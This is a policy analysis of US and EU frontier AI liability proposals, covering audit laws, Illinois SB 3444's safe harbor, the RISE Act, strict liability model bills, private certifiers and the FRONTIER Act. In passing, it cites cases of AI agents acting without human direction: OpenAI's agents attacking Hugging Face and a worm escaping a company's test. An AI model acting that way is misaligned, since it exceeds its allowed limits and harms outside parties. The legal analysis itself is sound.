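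One state's audit rule can affect how a developer operates nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that developers release the same models across the country and that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. A developer is unlikely to run separate safety programs for Illinois and Texas, so an audit for Illinois will mostly be an audit of the whole company.

But an auditor who checks a company's compliance with its own framework can only find out whether the company followed it. The two developers in the earlier example, with tolerances of 1% and 20% for working malware, would both pass if they tested as their frameworks promised. Under S. 6953-A, the auditor's job would have been harder and more useful. That version also prohibited unreasonable risk, so the auditor would have had to ask whether a 20% tolerance is reasonable. New York's legislature later dropped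 both the audits and the prohibition, and Illinois has brought back only the audits.

Audits could still do some good. A promise is more credible if an outsider will check it, and courts could see from published audit reports which developers do what they say. But Target had recently passed its payment card security assessment when thieves broke into its systems, which suggests some caution. Audits also give developers another reason to write frameworks that are easy to comply with.

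### A federal duty of care

The idea of a reasonable care standard returned in Congress in September 2026. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would be able to block the release of some models, and companies could challenge that in federal court. The negotiators, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published any text.

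Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary would also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

The bill's effect depends on that definition. If reasonable steps are the ones other developers take, each of the handful of companies would only have to show that its practices resemble the others'. Under Hand's meaning of "reasonable," the secretary could insist on a cost-effective safeguard that no developer had yet adopted. (The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would give much of this judgment to licensed private verifiers.) A power to block releases is also stronger than anything in SB 1047, because the government would use it before the harm, while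 most of SB 1047's penalties came after.

The draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. That might cover only statutes like SB 53, or negligence law as well. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" for approved medical devices also blocked injured patients' negligence claims. If an AI law used similar words, a developer that satisfied the commerce secretary might owe nothing to the people its model harmed. In effect, Congress would have created a safe harbor close to full immunity. As far as has been reported, the draft gave injured people no federal claim to replace the state claims they could lose.

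### Who should write the standard

On September 16, a coalition of 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate about the negotiations (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked that any federal law let "the government, not AI companies" set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. They also wanted it to require independent audits and let states set stricter rules. They argued mainly that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow best practices "or even their own commitments".

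Some signers had helped create the disclosure laws. Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, and Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. Signing the letter doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds. The letter welcomes transparency but calls it insufficient without binding standards, and SB 53 may have been the most that California would pass a year after the veto.

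AI companies disagree about regulation, as the fight over SB 53 showed. Rozen reported that leaders of some of the largest had called that week for slowing the technology's development, but that is not the same as accepting standards they didn't write. The usual argument for letting companies write the standards is that regulators know less and move more slowly. That argument has some force, but it is weaker against this letter than against most proposals because the signers asked for minimum standards. Outdated minimum standards don't push developers to improve, but developers can't use them as a defense, and states and courts can still require more.

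The negotiations stalled soon afterward. By September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar both acknowledged that no committee would act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. In October Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks. A House Democrat also circulated a draft that, in contrast to a safe harbor, would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

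Democrats then won both chambers, and by early December the debate was mostly about what they would do in January. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, Newsweek). Cruz will lose his committee chair, so the September draft is unlikely to survive in its old form.

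A Democratic bill would also be hard to enact. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) estimated that the party would likely hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills there need 60 votes to advance, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, suggesting that he would not sign new AI rules. The laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, a few days before the new Congress meets.

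## Illinois SB 3444, a shield for publishing a safety plan

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety plan and give them no protection from lawsuits in return. SB 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham filed in Illinois in February 2026, would not have required developers to publish anything. But a developer that published a safety plan and a short report on its model would have been immune from liability for some of the worst harms the model could cause, even if the developer's own carelessness had led to them.

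### Which harms the shield covered

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing, regardless of the company's revenue.

The immunity covers "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A chemical attack that injures 40 people falls outside the definition, as does a $2 billion cyberattack by a criminal who directs the model at every step. The same cyberattack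 would fall within the definition if agents carried it out on their own initiative, as OpenAI's agents acted at Hugging Face.

Other frontier AI bills use similar thresholds to decide when a developer has extra duties, but SB 3444 used them to decide when a developer's liability ended. As a result, a developer could owe less for causing more harm. If a careless release leads to 90 deaths and no other injuries, the developer faces an ordinary negligence suit and, at $10 million a death, could owe $900 million. If the same release leads to 150 deaths, the developer could owe nothing.

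Shavell's point about firms that can't pay offers a partial defense, but the leading developers could easily pay for a loss of $1.5 billion. Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $900 billion in May 2026, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* The shield would have started at a size of loss where the fear of paying could still affect these companies' decisions.

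### What a developer had to do

A developer would have kept the immunity unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that was only negligent would still have been immune. The bill doesn't limit the immunity to negligence claims, so it would also have blocked product liability and strict liability claims.

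The developer also had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol needed a "high-level summary" of seven topics:

- how the developer tests for critical harms;
- what thresholds it uses to identify a dangerous model, and what it may do if a model reaches one;
- what it does to reduce the risks, and how it checks that this works;
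- whether and how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects its models from theft;
- how it monitors a model it has deployed;
- how it decides that a model needs further assessment.

The transparency report had to summarize the results of the developer's assessments and the steps it took in response. The developer could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents. It didn't have to publish either one if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way.

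No agency would have reviewed these documents, and the bill sets no minimum for the tests, thresholds or safeguards they describe. The duty to follow the protocol also ends at release. A developer could apparently promise to monitor its model, stop the day after launch and stay protected, unless stopping was reckless.

### A careless developer that owes nothing

Suppose a developer's protocol includes a 50-question test of whether a new model can help make a biological weapon, and treats any score below 80% as safe. The model scores 70%, so the developer releases it without extra safeguards. Its rivals also pay $2 million to have biologists try to get dangerous help from each new model. Running that trial would have exposed the problem and led to a fix, cutting the chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.1%. A group then uses the model to make a weapon that kills 150 people.

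At $10 million a death, the loss is $1.5 billion. The trial would have cost $2 million and reduced expected harm by 0.4% of that loss, or $6 million, so skipping it was negligent under Hand's formula. The developer also did not meet its industry's standard practice, so even a clause protecting that practice would not have helped it.

Under SB 3444 the developer would owe nothing. The attack counts as a critical harm. The developer honestly thought its test was good enough, so it was careless but not reckless. Its protocol described a test and a threshold, and the developer could cover the other five topics in a few sentences, including one saying that it uses no outside assessors. It followed the protocol before release and reported the 70% score. The bill doesn't let a court consider whether the test was any good.

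A court facing 150 deaths would look for a way around this. The victims could argue that the developer was reckless because it knew what its rivals' trials had found in similar models and ignored it, or that such a thin document doesn't "manage, assess, and mitigate" risk, as the bill's definition of a protocol requires. The first argument seems stronger, but it would worsen the problem that worries Ramakrishnan, penalizing developers for what they know. A developer that ran the trial, saw a bad result and released the model anyway would look reckless, while one that never ran it could say it had only been careless.

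The shield would also have discouraged specific promises more strongly than New York's law does. A developer that broke such a promise before release could lose all its immunity, even if the lapse had nothing to do with the harm. With billions of dollars at stake, a developer's lawyers would want the vaguest plan that still mentioned all seven topics.

In the earlier example of five developers, a shield set at the median gave A and B a reason to spend more. A shield for disclosure protects A, which spends $10 million, as fully as E, which spends $60 million. It gives the careless firms no reason to improve and removes the careful firms' legal reason to stay ahead, at least for harms on this scale.

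### The other routes to immunity

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, though the bill did not mention proof of compliance. Alternatively, the developer could sign an agreement with a US federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models, help it evaluate them for risks such as cyberattacks, and let the government publish information about its evaluations of released models. Qualifying this way did not depend on the results of the evaluations.

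Testing by government experts was still the most valuable thing the bill could have encouraged, because someone outside the company would have examined the model. But Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had already signed testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer's report.

Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counted as complying with the Illinois act. Most large developers could therefore have gained immunity in Illinois for doing what California's SB 53 already required. New York's law preserves injured people's rights, yet a developer could have used its compliance with that law to defeat their claims in Illinois.

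The act would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. Even a modest federal reporting rule might have been enough, since the bill doesn't define overlap. Developers would then have returned to ordinary state liability, unless the federal law also blocked state lawsuits.

### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill on OpenAI's behalf in the spring of 2026 and argued against inconsistent state rules. According to Quartz (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that approaches like this one focus on "reducing the risk of serious harm" while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

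Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when a highly dangerous activity causes harm, and that the bill set the bar very low. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

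PPC Land (2026) cites a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The Secure AI Project, which opposed the bill, commissioned the poll. According to its policy director's description, the question didn't mention what developers would have to do in return. Cunningham wrote in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

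In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

That explanation fits poorly with the bill's text. Publishing a protocol was only a condition of the immunity, so without the safe harbor the bill would have required almost nothing. It really prohibited only false statements to the attorney general about a federal agreement. Transformer also reports that Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

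The bill never came to a vote, and on May 22 it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, the audit bill, which the governor signed in July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

### Disclosure in exchange for immunity in the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed a more careful version of the same trade in Congress in June 2025. Her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error.

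Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. It must also publish the model's specification, including the hidden instructions that shape its behavior, and tell professionals about the product's known failures. It can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. A developer loses the immunity if it commits reckless or willful misconduct.

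Unlike SB 3444, the RISE Act sets a standard of quality for the disclosure by requiring a model card at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". If a court took this to mean every peer, the most thorough developer would set the benchmark, and if it meant the typical peer, the benchmark would be close to the median. In both cases the comparison is between documents, so a developer with a mediocre product and an excellent description of it would qualify.

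Senator Cynthia Lummis argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity", because professionals remain responsible for the advice they give. Her bill does differ from the Illinois bill in this way. If a doctor carelessly accepts a wrong dose from an AI tool, the patient can still sue the doctor. But if the doctor checked the dose as any competent colleague would and the error was too subtle to catch, the doctor was not negligent, and the patient has no one to sue.

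The developer also has thirty days to update its documents after it discovers a new material failure. If it learns on March 1 that its tool miscalculates doses for children, it has until March 31, and it could keep its immunity if a child is harmed on March 20. The family would have to show that the developer's silence was reckless. The bill was to take effect in December 2025, but a year after its introduction it was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

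The best argument for trades like these starts from Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages disclosure. A developer with a shield has less to fear from publishing what it knows, and the government needs that information to write good rules. A shield for disclosure also doesn't declare any current practice good enough, so it can't turn an outdated practice into a legal standard. The argument fits the RISE Act fairly well, because few developers would otherwise publish their hidden instructions. It gives little support to SB 3444, which would have shielded developers in return for disclosures that California already required.

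### Liability whatever the industry does

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published two model bills for states to adopt. One of them, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It would apply to harm on nearly the same scale as SB 3444, at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, and would also cover major disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither following industry practice nor using the best available safeguards would be a defense. The bill would exempt deployers and users, though other laws would still apply to them.

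The table shows the developer's expected costs from skipping or running the $2 million trial in the biological weapon example, as estimated before the attack. It assumes that victims always sue and that courts apply each rule correctly.

| Rule | Skip the trial | Run the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 3444 | $0 | $2 million |
| Ordinary negligence | $7.5 million | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $7.5 million | $3.5 million |

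Negligence law would be enough to make the developer run the trial if courts always recognized carelessness. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that they can't, because the company holds the evidence of how it designed and tested its model. If victims could prove negligence only one time in five, skipping the trial would cost the developer $1.5 million on average, less than running it. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove negligence, but they must still show that the model caused the harm.

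Strict liability also makes the developer pay for the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution, which is $1.5 million in the example. A developer that expects to earn only $1 million from a release would go ahead under negligence law but cancel it under strict liability. Canceling is better if nobody else gains from the release. But if the release would bring others $5 million in benefits that the developer can't charge for, canceling it leaves the public worse off. This is Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence and the strongest objection to the institute's bill.

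The institute also describes these harms as too large for any insurer to absorb, yet its bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Victims of the largest disasters could win in court and collect little. PPC Land reports that Bullock favors compulsory insurance, partly because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on state bills to increase developers' liability, warned against having the government cover the largest AI losses, as it does for nuclear accidents, without regulating AI as strictly as nuclear power. He said scientists broadly agree on how to prevent a nuclear accident but have no such agreement about AI.

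The second bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), sets no minimum harm and does consider the developer's conduct. It would treat a frontier model as a product, and a court deciding whether the model was defective would consider its controls and the developer's safety protocols and pre-release testing. Complying with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability". This is close to Hand's rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, extended to product claims.

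It also addresses the incentive not to look for risks. A court would have to consider whether the developer's testing was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence", so never running the biologists' trial would count against the developer. The developer would have to keep its test results and incident reports for at least six years, and if it couldn't produce them, the court could assume they were unfavorable.

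## Legal protection granted by private certifiers

SB 3444 would have protected developers that published safety plans, even if nobody had judged the plans. Under another design, the government licenses private specialists to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them, and certified developers gain protection from lawsuits. Supporters expect specialists to keep the standards more current than a legislature can. The main worry is that developers, who choose and pay their certifier, will pick the most lenient one.

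### Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes this design in detail. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted the idea in California and Virginia.

Under Ball's plan, a legislature creates a commission of officials from technical agencies such as NIST, along with outside appointees. The commission licenses private bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the AI industry. It has no general power to write safety rules. Instead, each private body publishes technical standards and audits its clients against them every year. These bodies mainly certify companies rather than individual models, since Ball thinks rules aimed at particular models go out of date too quickly. Joining is voluntary, and developers that stay out remain subject to ordinary tort law.

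Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost and method. One might specialize in models whose weights anyone can download, and another in startups that build agents on other companies' models. He took much of this from a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The plan should reduce lock-in in two ways. Certifiers are supposed to demand more than ordinary care, and they can raise their standards without waiting for a legislature. Maine's guidelines for doctors and the federal standard for car seats went out of date partly because only a government body could change them.

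### What the shield covers

A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The protection would not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, so it would mostly remove liability for ordinary carelessness about misuse. It would not affect claims under statutes, such as consumer protection and civil rights laws.

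The developer also stays liable for harm that its own use of a model causes to outsiders. The shield would not cover the worm that escaped from a company's test in van der Merwe and colleagues' example, or the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It would apply if a criminal had prompted the same model to write the same worm.

Ball justifies the line by comparing AI to the telephone network. Victims of a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a company that sells general intelligence could never pay for everything people do with it. He also objects that judges and juries without expertise would set the first real safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them.

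The comparison with phone companies is only partly convincing. They can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, but AI developers already test their models for dangerous abilities and block many harmful requests. If certification ended liability for doing this carelessly, developers' incentive to be careful would have to come from the certifier's standards instead. Ball accepts that the platform industries he cites are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

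Ball offers weaker versions for legislators who find a full shield too generous. The shield could cover only harms below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption of care or no protection above it. Alternatively, certified developers could receive only the presumption, whatever the size of the harm. Ball expects some developers would then decide not to join.

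The version with a limit keeps the threat of liability for the largest disasters. This is nearly the reverse of SB 3444, which would have protected developers only in those cases. Under Ball's limit, a developer that carelessly enabled a $300 million fraud would owe nothing, but it could owe the full amount for a $2 billion cyberattack. Somebody would have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit, and Ball suggests naming a neutral party to do it.

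Even full legal protection might attract few developers to certification. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that some courts may treat misuse by outsiders as unforeseeable, in which case a developer would often win without a certificate.

### How a certifier loses its license

The commission reviews each certifier periodically and can revoke its license for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations. Every developer the certifier covers then loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, because each developer's protection would depend on the conduct of the others.

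Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year in safety costs, and the shield is worth $100 million a year. If the certifier lost its license and the developer needed six months to qualify with another, the developer would lose $50 million of protection. It would still gain by choosing the lenient certifier unless the yearly chance of revocation was above 40%. If revocation also exposed the developer to $1 billion in claims over past harm, a chance of about 2% would be enough to deter it. Ball doesn't say whether revocation would apply retroactively, and the effectiveness of his remedy depends heavily on the answer.

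The commission may also hesitate to use its revocation power. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, one revocation could strip protection from half the industry. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and expects the commission to save it for serious misconduct, so moderately lax certifiers would probably keep operating.

### California's SB 813

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, began in 2025 with a much broader shield than Ball's. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813* (2025), the attorney general would have licensed private certifiers, and anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified AI system would have had an affirmative defense. The defense would have covered the developer's own mistakes as well as misuse by others, and only intentional misconduct would have defeated it.

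The committee's staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving system and sends the cars out anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover damages from the company or the developer. Under Ball's plan, the company's conduct would probably count as reckless, and the shield would not cover a self-driving system's own error in any case.

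The bill set an ambitious benchmark by requiring certifiers to check that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices. Licenses would have lasted three years, and the attorney general could have revoked one if new technology made the certifier's methods obsolete or if a certified system caused significant harm. But the attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. According to the analysis, Fathom considered itself one of the few organizations qualified to become a certifier.

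Business and trial lawyers' groups both objected. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company could already show a jury that it had met a good standard, so the defense mattered only when the standard was bad.

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves certifiers | What certification earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
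| March 2025 | Attorney general | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took care |
| January 2026 | New state commission | No legal protection |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as relevant evidence |

McNerney agreed to the presumption at the committee's hearing in April 2025. The presumption was weak, because a plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A plaintiff suing for negligence has to offer evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have decided few cases. In May 2025, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations placed the bill on its suspense file, where it holds costly bills.

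When the bill returned in January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed a liability provision among the bill's contents. TechNet, an industry group, now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives". By July the plan had two levels of standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Ordinary auditors would check whether a system met the legal minimum, and independent verification organizations would check whether it substantially exceeded it. Legislators dropped both levels in the final weeks, along with the commission that was to write them.

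Governor Newsom signed a reduced version of the bill on September 9. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving verification organizations. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

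California therefore ended up close to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. The provision makes it relevant whether an audit took place but doesn't mention the result, so a plaintiff could presumably point to an audit that found problems. Under the law, the incentive to seek approval is mostly reputational. BSA, a software industry group, objected in August that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers, and the final text still leaves most of those qualifications to the agency.

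### Virginia's SB 384

Virginia's SB 384 also began as a licensing bill. As introduced in 2026, it would have let the state's information technology agency license verification organizations with help from an advisory board, according to a summary by VPAP (2026). The summary mentions no legal protection for developers approved by those organizations. In February a committee replaced the bill's text with an order for a study (Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026)).

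Governor Abigail Spanberger signed that version in April, after it had passed 84–14 and 40–0. Fathom (2026) called Virginia the first state to advance the idea through legislation. The law, Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, asks the legislature's technology commission to evaluate a framework for verification organizations and, if it recommends one, the feasibility of licensing them. The commission's report is due by November 1, 2026.

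### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would make licensed verifiers compulsory and give developers no legal protection. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have had a federal center license verification organizations to check developers' compliance twice a year and judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

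The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reserves these verifiers for the biggest developers, those that over three years have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the department and the developer on whether the developer's plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". These reviews go further than the Illinois audits, which check only whether a developer followed its own plan.

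The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hand's formula instead compares the cost of a safeguard with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $4 billion, which a $100 million safeguard would cut to $1 billion. The model meets the bill's definition without the safeguard, because its benefits exceed the expected loss. Under Hand's formula, the developer would be negligent for omitting the safeguard, because it could have prevented $3 billion of expected harm for $100 million. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable risk the bill's definition allows. The department could demand more through its minimum requirements for assessments, and a verifier could recommend the safeguard anyway.

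The gap matters less because the bill has no safe harbor for developers, so a favorable report doesn't protect them in court. A jury could hear both that a verifier found the mitigation acceptable and that a cheap safeguard was missing. Developers must publish redacted versions of the reports, which plaintiffs could use as evidence. The bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it preserves generally applicable law, which should include negligence. Even a state law making frontier developers strictly liable might survive, since liability isn't one of those three subjects.

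Verifiers would get nearly complete immunity. If a catastrophe followed a careless assessment, victims could sue the developer but not the verifier, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed it. Small organizations could hardly pay for such disasters, and few would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But with this immunity, a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license.

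The licensing rules partly make up for this. The department must revoke a verifier's license if models it verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer was to blame for not making it. A verifier can therefore protect its license by reporting problems and recommending adequate fixes. The department could also order extra assessments to check earlier findings.

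Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. If the bill is still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House controlled by Democrats.

### Do companies choose the easiest certifier?

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff predicted a "race to the bottom" among California's certifiers but offered no evidence. The closest American precedent is in children's privacy. Under a 1998 law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves private programs that check how websites handle children's data. A site that follows an approved program's guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule. Sites choose and pay their program, which must review each site every year.

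Some of the programs monitored their members poorly. TRUSTe, one of the first to win approval, paid $200,000 in 2014 to settle FTC charges that between 2006 and 2013 it had skipped more than 1,000 yearly reviews of companies displaying its privacy seals. In 2017 it paid New York $100,000 over children's sites it had not properly checked for tracking software. In 2021, FTC staff warned another program, Aristotle, that it might not be monitoring its members well enough. Aristotle withdrew, and the FTC took it off the approved list, the first such removal in about twenty years.

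These cases show that a government license doesn't make a certifier diligent and that regulators can take years to notice, but they don't show that careless companies seek out careless certifiers. Benjamin Edelman found evidence that they do in a 2011 study of general privacy seals. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, while sites certified by a stricter program were slightly more trustworthy than average. These seals gave no protection from lawsuits, and such protection would have made an easily obtained certificate even more attractive.

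Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the credit rating agencies that rate them, and for decades regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher corporate bond ratings where a third agency, Fitch, had taken more of their business, and that those ratings were worse at predicting default. Ball hopes competition will improve quality, the opposite of what they found.

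Competition has also raised standards. When Standard & Poor's entered the market for rating insurance companies, which A.M. Best had dominated, it demanded stronger finances for a comparable grade. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found in 2012 that the better insurers in each of Best's grades paid for the second rating to show customers that they were stronger than others with the same grade.

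The difference is probably that a strict rating helped a strong insurer because customers could tell the two agencies apart, while legal protection is the same whoever grants it. In the earlier example of five developers, A could therefore get the same protection from a lenient certifier that E gets from a demanding one. E might still pay for the stricter certificate to impress customers, and Ball expects reputation to matter to companies selling to regulated industries. But a developer that wants only legal protection has no reason to pay for more than the minimum.

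Frontier AI adds a difficulty because certifiers have so few potential customers. A certifier with two clients loses half its income if it fails one of them and that client leaves. Companies that rate thousands of bonds or websites depend less on any one customer.

### Paying and choosing certifiers differently

California's law bars approved verifiers from accepting fees that depend on an assessment's results. This removes the most direct financial pressure on them, but a developer that dislikes a result can still hire a different verifier the next year.

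A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own certifiers. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

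Ball's plan, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act all let developers choose their certifier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators in June 2026. That proposal is closer to the Gujarat design. Assigning certifiers would remove the competition Ball wants, though a commission could still license several with different methods and rotate developers among them.

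The repeated measurements may be harder to copy in AI safety than the payment system. An inspector can return to a chimney and take another reading, and a second team could rerun a test of whether a model writes working malware. But two honest verifiers could disagree widely about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe, so a second opinion would not show whether the first verifier had been lenient.

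## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the largest models must manage the risks those models pose, and the European Commission judges directly, without private certifiers, whether they have done enough. The act lets developers show that they have by following a code of practice that independent experts wrote after consulting the industry, and eventually by following a formal European standard. Following either one helps a developer in its dealings with the Commission but does not limit what it owes to people its models harm.

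### Three routes to compliance

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of these models must test them with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the hardware they run on. Article 53 adds duties on documentation and copyright for general-purpose models more broadly. Both sets of duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

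| Route | Who writes the benchmark | What following it earns | Available in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after consulting developers and others | A recognized way to show compliance, which the Commission can still question | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A presumption that the developer complies | No |
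| Other adequate means | The developer | Whatever the Commission accepts | Yes |

Developers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard exists. In the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission can therefore ask a developer that has followed the code in full to do more.

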